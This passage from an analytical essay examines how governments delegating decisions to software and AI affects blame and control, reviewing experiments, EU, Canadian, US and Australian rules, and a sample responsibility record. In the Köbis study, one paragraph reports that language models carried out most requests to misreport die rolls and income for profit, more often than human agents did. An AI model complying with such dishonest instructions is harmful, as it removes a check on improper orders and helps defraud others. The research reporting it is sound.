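Politicians act on their expectations, so it also matters whether people facing a hard decision prefer to give it to a machine. Hüholt and Szech tested this with 5,639 participants. Each could choose between a $5 donation that would buy one child a mosquito net and a $7 donation that would give seven children vitamin A. Both can save lives. Participants could also hand the choice to an AI system or another participant, but then they would never learn the result. The researchers made the donation for one participant in ten.

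In the first experiment, mostly with students, 17% of participants handed the choice to the AI when they could, and 6.75% handed it to a person. In broader samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% handed it to the AI and 18.3% to a person. When the choice had real rather than hypothetical consequences, delegation to AI rose from 25.9% to 29.7%, while delegation to a person fell from 20.7% to 15.9%.

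Hüholt and Szech conclude that AI makes it easier to shed responsibility because people can tell themselves that it decides better. They note that participants who could delegate to AI rated its abilities higher when the stakes were real, at 2.81 out of 5 against 2.63. The difference is small, and people may have thought harder about the AI when it mattered. Participants' own explanations are also mixed evidence. In the first experiment, 44% of those who chose the AI said it would decide better, and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who chose a person, 4% gave the first reason and 44% the second. The AI was a network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so there was little reason to think it would decide better than they did.

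Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, looked at what people ask a machine to do. Participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others instructed a machine to report for them. Two experiments, with 597 and 801 people, gave almost the same results:

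| How the participant reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

People cheated more when their instructions to the machine were vaguer. To cheat with a rule, they had to write that a two should be reported as a six, but with the dial they could ask for profit and let the machine do the misreporting. A government department can give a similarly vague instruction by setting a target, such as the sum that the Dutch benefits office promised to bring in each year from fraud control. An investigator who finds no improper rule in a system should therefore also ask for the targets that officials gave its designers.

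Two other results weaken the idea that people seek out machines as cover. In the second experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did so with every kind of instruction, though the researchers had expected more to delegate when the instructions were vague. When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they asked for about as much cheating from humans as from machines in the die game. In a tax game, they asked for only slightly less from humans, telling human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machines 82.9%.

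The delegates' behavior differed much more than the instructions they received. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may have changed, but the result supports the worry that obedient software removes a check on improper orders, which could benefit an official even if no voters are fooled.

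Nobody watched or punished the participants in either project, so their wish to feel less responsible may not carry over to a minister who fears losing an election. In *Ain't blaming you*, Ismagilova and Ploner (2025) made participants answer to someone. Agents made a risky investment for another person, could rely on an algorithm, and received rewards or penalties. If the agents wanted an excuse for bad luck, they should have relied on the algorithm more when the penalties came after the outcome was known, but they didn't.

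The Kentucky bail decisions suggest otherwise, if Albright is right that judges expected to be blamed less because of the algorithm's recommendation. The American experiments suggest those judges were wrong about the public. But they may have been thinking of newspapers or colleagues, whose reactions nobody surveyed.

### Who welcomes the hand-over

Some citizens want a machine to take over because they distrust the person now in charge. In *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) asked about 2,500 Americans in the summer of 2024 whether AI should set the Federal Reserve's base interest rate. President Trump had first appointed the chair, Jerome Powell, and President Biden had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully link him to either party. Support for AI was higher among people who learned that a president of the other party had appointed him. It rose by more than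 45% among those whose view of Powell changed because of the information, but the average effect on everyone who read it was smaller.

These respondents may have wanted a neutral decision-maker, but software is set up to meet a goal that somebody chooses. If the party they oppose also chooses that goal, they have given up a named chair whom Congress can question and gained very little. Their support would still help a government that wanted to automate, since voters might welcome software in place of officials they dislike.

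A government can also win support by reminding people of human failings. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports a survey that asked 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely discrimination was if AI or human recruiters chose staff for public jobs. Half considered the humans first, and they then viewed AI more favourably. Australian officials made a similar comparison when they defended their home-care algorithm, but that comparison doesn't show how well the algorithm works.

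People who accept the software may still feel that they have lost something. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,198 people in Britain descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. Some described the work as officials do it now, and others described AI doing routine tasks with clear benefits. The AI version raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but also raised the sense of losing control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. That measure included agreement that "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect one's life.

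Other versions added a paragraph about a risk, such as the state becoming unable to manage without AI, and trust fell below its level for human officials. The share of people who felt a loss of control rose from 45.4% in the human version to 81.6% in the version about the state depending on AI. Wuttke and colleagues expect citizens to turn against these systems as their drawbacks become better known. They may be right, but the comparison was uneven because nobody read a matching paragraph about biased or careless officials. The Exeter result suggests that such a paragraph would have made the AI look better.

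### A study that could settle it

Most of these experiments compare a machine's mistake with a person's. The accusation is that a minister chose the rule and then blamed the computer for the result, and people may react differently once they learn this. A better experiment would use a case like the lowered threshold in the invented benefits office, in six versions. Software would apply the minister's threshold in three of them, and caseworkers would apply it in the other three. In each set of three, the minister would accept responsibility in one version, blame the software or the caseworkers in another, and say nothing in the third. Respondents would rate how much the minister was to blame after reading the minister's response, if any, and again after reading an auditor's finding that the minister had ordered the change. The researchers would ask the same people again three months later,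 because scandals can last for months.

The sample would have to be large. James and his co-authors found that delegation inside an English council reduced politicians' blame by about 4 points out of 100. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of *d* points, each version needs about 15.7 × (*s*/*d*)² people, where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. If *s* is 25 points and *d* is 4, each version needs about 610 people, and six versions need about 3,700. If a third of them drop out before the last interview, the researchers have to recruit 5,500. They should run the study with the same text in at least China, the Netherlands and the United States, where the existing results conflict, and use both separate and shared ratings of blame.

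Even this would only measure opinions about an invented minister. In the judge experiments, what respondents read made no difference to whether they would vote for the judge, so changes in blame may not affect votes. If a government introduced a system district by district in random order, researchers could compare the governing party's electoral losses in districts with and without the software. They would have to count wrong decisions in both, because software that makes more mistakes than the staff did could lose the party more votes overall even if voters forgave each mistake more easily.

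The most useful result would be how blame changes after the auditor's finding. If it fell when the minister blamed the computer and rose again once people learned who had set the threshold, the excuse would work only while the record stayed hidden. If it stayed low, publishing the record would not be enough to make the minister answer to voters, and parliament or a court would have to hold the minister accountable.

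## Writing rules that keep a named person responsible

Parliament or a court can hold a minister accountable for a threshold only if someone can find out who set it. In most of the cases so far, investigators had to work this out afterwards from emails, spreadsheets and testimony. Lawmakers have tried to make public bodies record it in advance, for example by requiring them to name an official or publish a register. A government could meet several of these requirements and still leave both the blame question and the control question unanswered.

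### What each tool can answer

| Tool | Blame question | Control question |
|---|---|---|
| Named responsible official | Yes, if the official can change the rule | No |
| Written reasons | Yes, if the person who chose the rule wrote them beforehand | No |
| Explanation and human review for the person affected | Partly, since it rarely covers who chose the rule | Partly, if the reviewer can change the result |
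| Public register | No | No |
| Impact assessment | Partly, since it shows what officials knew | Only if someone outside can stop the project |
| Logs available to courts | Yes | Yes |
| Audits of reviewers | Partly, since they show whether it is fair to blame staff | Yes, for the power staff still have |
| Parliament's approval of the rule | Yes, since a minister must defend it | Yes |

A log entry showing that one account lowered the threshold is evidence of who made the change and how few people it took. A register doesn't provide this evidence, because an entry can describe a system without naming anyone. But people need a register to learn that a system exists before they can use the other tools on it. In an impact assessment, officials write down whom a system might harm before it starts. This mainly proves what they knew, so an official who signed a warning about 5,700 wrongly stopped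 payments cannot later claim to be surprised.

Naming an official helps only if that person could have decided otherwise. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) tells departments that a law authorising automated decisions must nominate a natural person, by post or title, as ultimately responsible. Such laws typically treat the system's decision as made by that person, usually the minister or the head of the agency. Nobody can then argue in court that the computer decided. But an agency head who is legally treated as having made 200,000 decisions in a year may not know who set the threshold the system used.

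Australian social security law already contained a clause like this during Robodebt. It let the head of the department use computer programs for any decision under that law and treated the results as the head's own. Even so, the department sent out unlawful demands for more than four years. Parliament had approved the use of computers in general but had never seen the averaging rule. Its approval would have meant more if the bill had contained the rule, because members could then have tested it on someone who worked for only half the year.

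OPC warns departments that Senate committees will check whether a bill lets software make decisions that need judgement, such as whether a person made reasonable efforts. Members can still pass a weak bill. Santow and Sacher (June 2026) criticised a disability insurance bill because it would allow automated decisions in a sensitive area with few safeguards. Santow is a former Human Rights Commissioner of Australia.

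### The law in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, whether by AI or by fixed rules, if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, decisions the person has explicitly consented to, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

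An office can evade a rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding an employee who approves everything. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German firm that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks decided. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An office that pointed to its human reviewers to avoid these duties, as the Dutch benefits office could, would now have to explain how much the reviewers' decisions depended on the score.

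The GDPR may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states have agreed a position on amending it. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EU institutions will negotiate next, so the existing text still applies.

The AI Act adds duties for public bodies that use "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for deciding who receives public benefits. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, on the European Commission's help site, requires these bodies to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months and tell people that the system is helping to decide about them. They may not use a system that is missing from the EU's database. Article 27 requires them to assess the effects on fundamental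 rights before first use. Under Article 86, a person can obtain an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the result. None of these articles requires the body to tell the person affected by a decision who set the threshold.

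Public bodies do not have to meet these duties yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the starting date for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 for systems already in use before the new starting date, unless the design changes significantly. A department that installs a risk model in November 2027 therefore gains more than two and a half years, and has a reason not to improve it. The date for the right to an explanation did not move, but the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those start in December 2027.

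The AI Act also largely leaves out software that only applies rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging formula would probably fall outside it, but the Dutch risk model would not. An official who wanted to avoid the Act could replace a statistical model with a crude filter, like the one that flagged every Dutch family claiming more than €20,000.

### Canada, the United States and Australia

Canada's rules are the most complete of the four, though they are internal government policy rather than a statute. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees the civil service, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 and revised it in 2025. The directive covers both AI and software that follows fixed rules, even when the software only assists an official. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four levels, based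 on how serious and how reversible its effects are, and publishes the result. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

The directive makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme responsible for these steps, unless the head of the department names somebody else. That official is a good person to hold responsible because they run the programme and can usually change it. The weakness is that departments complete the questionnaire themselves, and a low score exempts them from the stricter duties.

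The White House budget office's memorandum of 3 April 2025 requires American agencies to test "high-impact" AI and keep it under human oversight. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. The agency that wants to use a tool normally decides for itself whether the label applies. According to the government's inventory, which Caputo cites, agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as high-impact. In the humanities grants case, the government's lawyers said ChatGPT had only informed the reasons, and on that account its answers would not have been a principal basis for any decision. Citizens generally cannot sue an agency for ignoring such a memorandum.

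In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo thinks this makes it easier for the public to see who is responsible. The ruling also gives the president more control, and a president who answers for 3,611 uses of AI is unlikely to know who wrote a particular prompt.

Australia still has no general law on automated decisions. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework and a body to audit such systems. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on the framework in 2024 with *Use of automated decision-making by government*. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government later asked the Attorney-General to develop the framework.

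On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require transparency about where agencies use automation, a human override for high-risk decisions and a fast right to review (*Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would carry out both of the commission's recommendations. A news report on Chaney's website (2026) says the government is unlikely to support it because it is preparing its own safeguards. For now, the rules depend on each statute, and OPC notes that its guidance for drafters is not official policy.

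### How the rules fail

All of these rules can produce paperwork without accountability. A reviewer may have the authority that Article 26 requires and still merely sign. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control". It asks for the named reviewer, that person's authority, what triggers an intervention, whom the reviewer can turn to, and a record of what happened. Even this information would not show whether reviewers notice mistakes, and Article 26 does not require anyone to measure that.

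An auditor can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting some. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures. A benefits office could add 50 files with a known mistake to the queue each month and count how many the reviewers correct. If they correct 45, the office can fairly say that a person checks the decisions, but if they correct five, it should stop saying so and find out why. One likely reason, according to Sattlegger and colleagues, is that staff who see only the system's output have no independent grounds for disagreeing with it.

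Registers fail when departments don't fill them in. In February 2024 the British government said that departments would have to publish their algorithmic tools on a central register. That November The Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a use of AI since then, although departments later added entries. The EU's rule is better because it makes it illegal for authorities to use unregistered systems. But suppliers can declare that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, and the EU no longer requires them to publish a summary of their grounds. Journalists can't ask for the full assessment, although national authorities still can.

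Officials can also invent reasons after the fact, and a language model can now write a plausible justification for any decision in seconds. A date stamp that the office cannot alter shows whether the reason came before the decision. An auditor can check whether it was the real reason by running the case again. Suppose the threshold for stopping a payment is a score of 70, a claim scores 75, and the office's letter gives unreported earnings as the reason. The auditor corrects the earnings and recalculates the score. If it falls to 60, the reason holds up. If it falls only to 72, the office would have stopped the payment anyway, and the letter was at best incomplete.

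Logs are useless if an agency deletes them before anyone asks for them. DOGE cancelled the humanities grants in April 2025, and the judge ordered the government to supply the missing records in December. An agency that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted them by then, unless the lawsuit had already required it to keep them. Robodebt's victims had to find payslips from as far back as 2010. A fairer rule would make an office keep its logs for as long as it can demand money from the person concerned.

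### A one-page responsibility record

Much of what these laws leave out would fit on one page. The record below is for the invented benefits office when its threshold falls from 80 to 70. All names and sums are also invented.

| Choice | Decision | Who and when | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The score predicts overpayment, not fraud | Ruth Adeyemi, director of benefits, 4 June 2025 | Staff can check an overpayment against records but cannot measure intent |
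| Threshold | 70, down from 80 | Martin Hale, head of investigations, 2 March 2026 | Finds 300 more overpayments; stops payment to 5,700 more people with valid claims |
| Consequence | Payment stops during the review | Ruth Adeyemi, 4 June 2025 | Money is hard to recover once people have spent it |
| Supplier | Corvane Ltd; no new version without Hale's written consent | Ines Duarte, head of purchasing, 12 May 2025 | The only bidder that allowed outside testing |
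| Override | Any investigator can restore payment the same day, with one sentence of explanation | Martin Hale, 2 March 2026 | Staff find some errors within minutes |
| Instructions and objections | The minister's office asked for more recoveries on 9 February; the head of casework objected on 26 February | Entered by Martin Hale | Hale judged the extra recoveries worth the delays |
| Review date | 1 September 2026; the threshold returns to 80 unless Hale signs a new record | Chosen by the internal auditor | Six months covers four full rounds of reviews |

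The reasons need figures that a critic can check. Suppose the average overpayment is £800, an investigation costs £30 and claimants receive £90 a week. Lowering the threshold leads to 6,000 more investigations, which cost £180,000 and find 300 overpayments worth £240,000, so the office gains £60,000. It also withholds six weeks of payments from the 5,700 people whose claims were valid, which is £540 each and about £3.1 million in all. Hale may still think this worthwhile, and a member of parliament who disagrees will know to question Hale.

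The record answers the blame question because Hale gave his reasons before anyone complained. To answer the control question, an investigator would compare the record with the previous version and see whether fewer people now have to agree to a change. The entry for instructions matters most here because it shows whether the threshold was Hale's idea. Officials may want to leave it blank, but Hale has good reason to fill it in, because it protects him if the minister later denies having asked. If he falsely entered "none", that would be evidence of deceit.

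The consequence has its own line because in the Dutch scandal the policy did far more damage than the score. The review date applies a point that Sattlegger and colleagues take from the philosopher Robert Goodin, that a responsible person makes sure a process is working, checks it from time to time and changes it if it fails.

Three further arrangements would make the record harder to evade:

- The software reads its threshold from the record, so nobody can change the number without signing a new one.
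- The auditor receives a copy on the same day.
- Letters to claimants quote the record's number, so that a claimant can ask for it.

None of this proves that the stated reasons are sincere. A department could also put a junior employee's name on the page. An investigator should therefore ask whether the named person could safely have refused and, if not, who gave the instructions.

### What the rules cost

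Critics object that such rules slow down useful software and leave people with the human decisions it would have replaced. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and that the 2026 changes only provided more time. Caputo describes how procedures accumulate in the United States, where changing one number in an air-quality standard took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page introduction. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, favours clear rules but points out that AI can speed up routine work and free staff for complex cases.

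Delay can do harm. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 8% of 50,000 claims a year and a program would wrongly refuse 4%. Each month the office spends on paperwork before adopting the program would then lead to about 167 more wrongful refusals, and a six-month assessment would lead to 1,000. Human decisions can also be biased in ways that nobody records.

The EU's experience partly supports the critics. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards on high-risk AI, and had published only one by October 2026. Companies and public bodies spent years preparing for duties whose details had not been settled, and the people those duties should protect will now wait until at least December 2027. But an authority doesn't need a technical standard to name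 an official, write down a threshold or keep a log, so lawmakers could have brought in those duties on time.

The reply to the objection is that the work a duty requires depends on whether it applies to each system or to each decision. If the one-page record takes three officials a working day each, that is 24 hours, or less than a second for each of the office's 100,000 claims. Six minutes of human review for every claim would take 10,000 hours, and reviewing only the 8,000 claims that the software flags would take 800. Caputo makes a similar point about audits, since one evaluation of a system can serve many decisions. The objection is therefore strong against requiring a person to check everything, but weak against requiring somebody to sign for the threshold.

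The comparison between 8% and 4% also supports some of the rules it is used to argue against. Getting those figures requires testing the program and the caseworkers on the same files, which is a large part of a good impact assessment. A sensible law would let an office with such results start using the program quickly, and let software approve claims alone while a person checks refusals. It would also require offices that keep human caseworkers to test them in the same way and publish their error rate.
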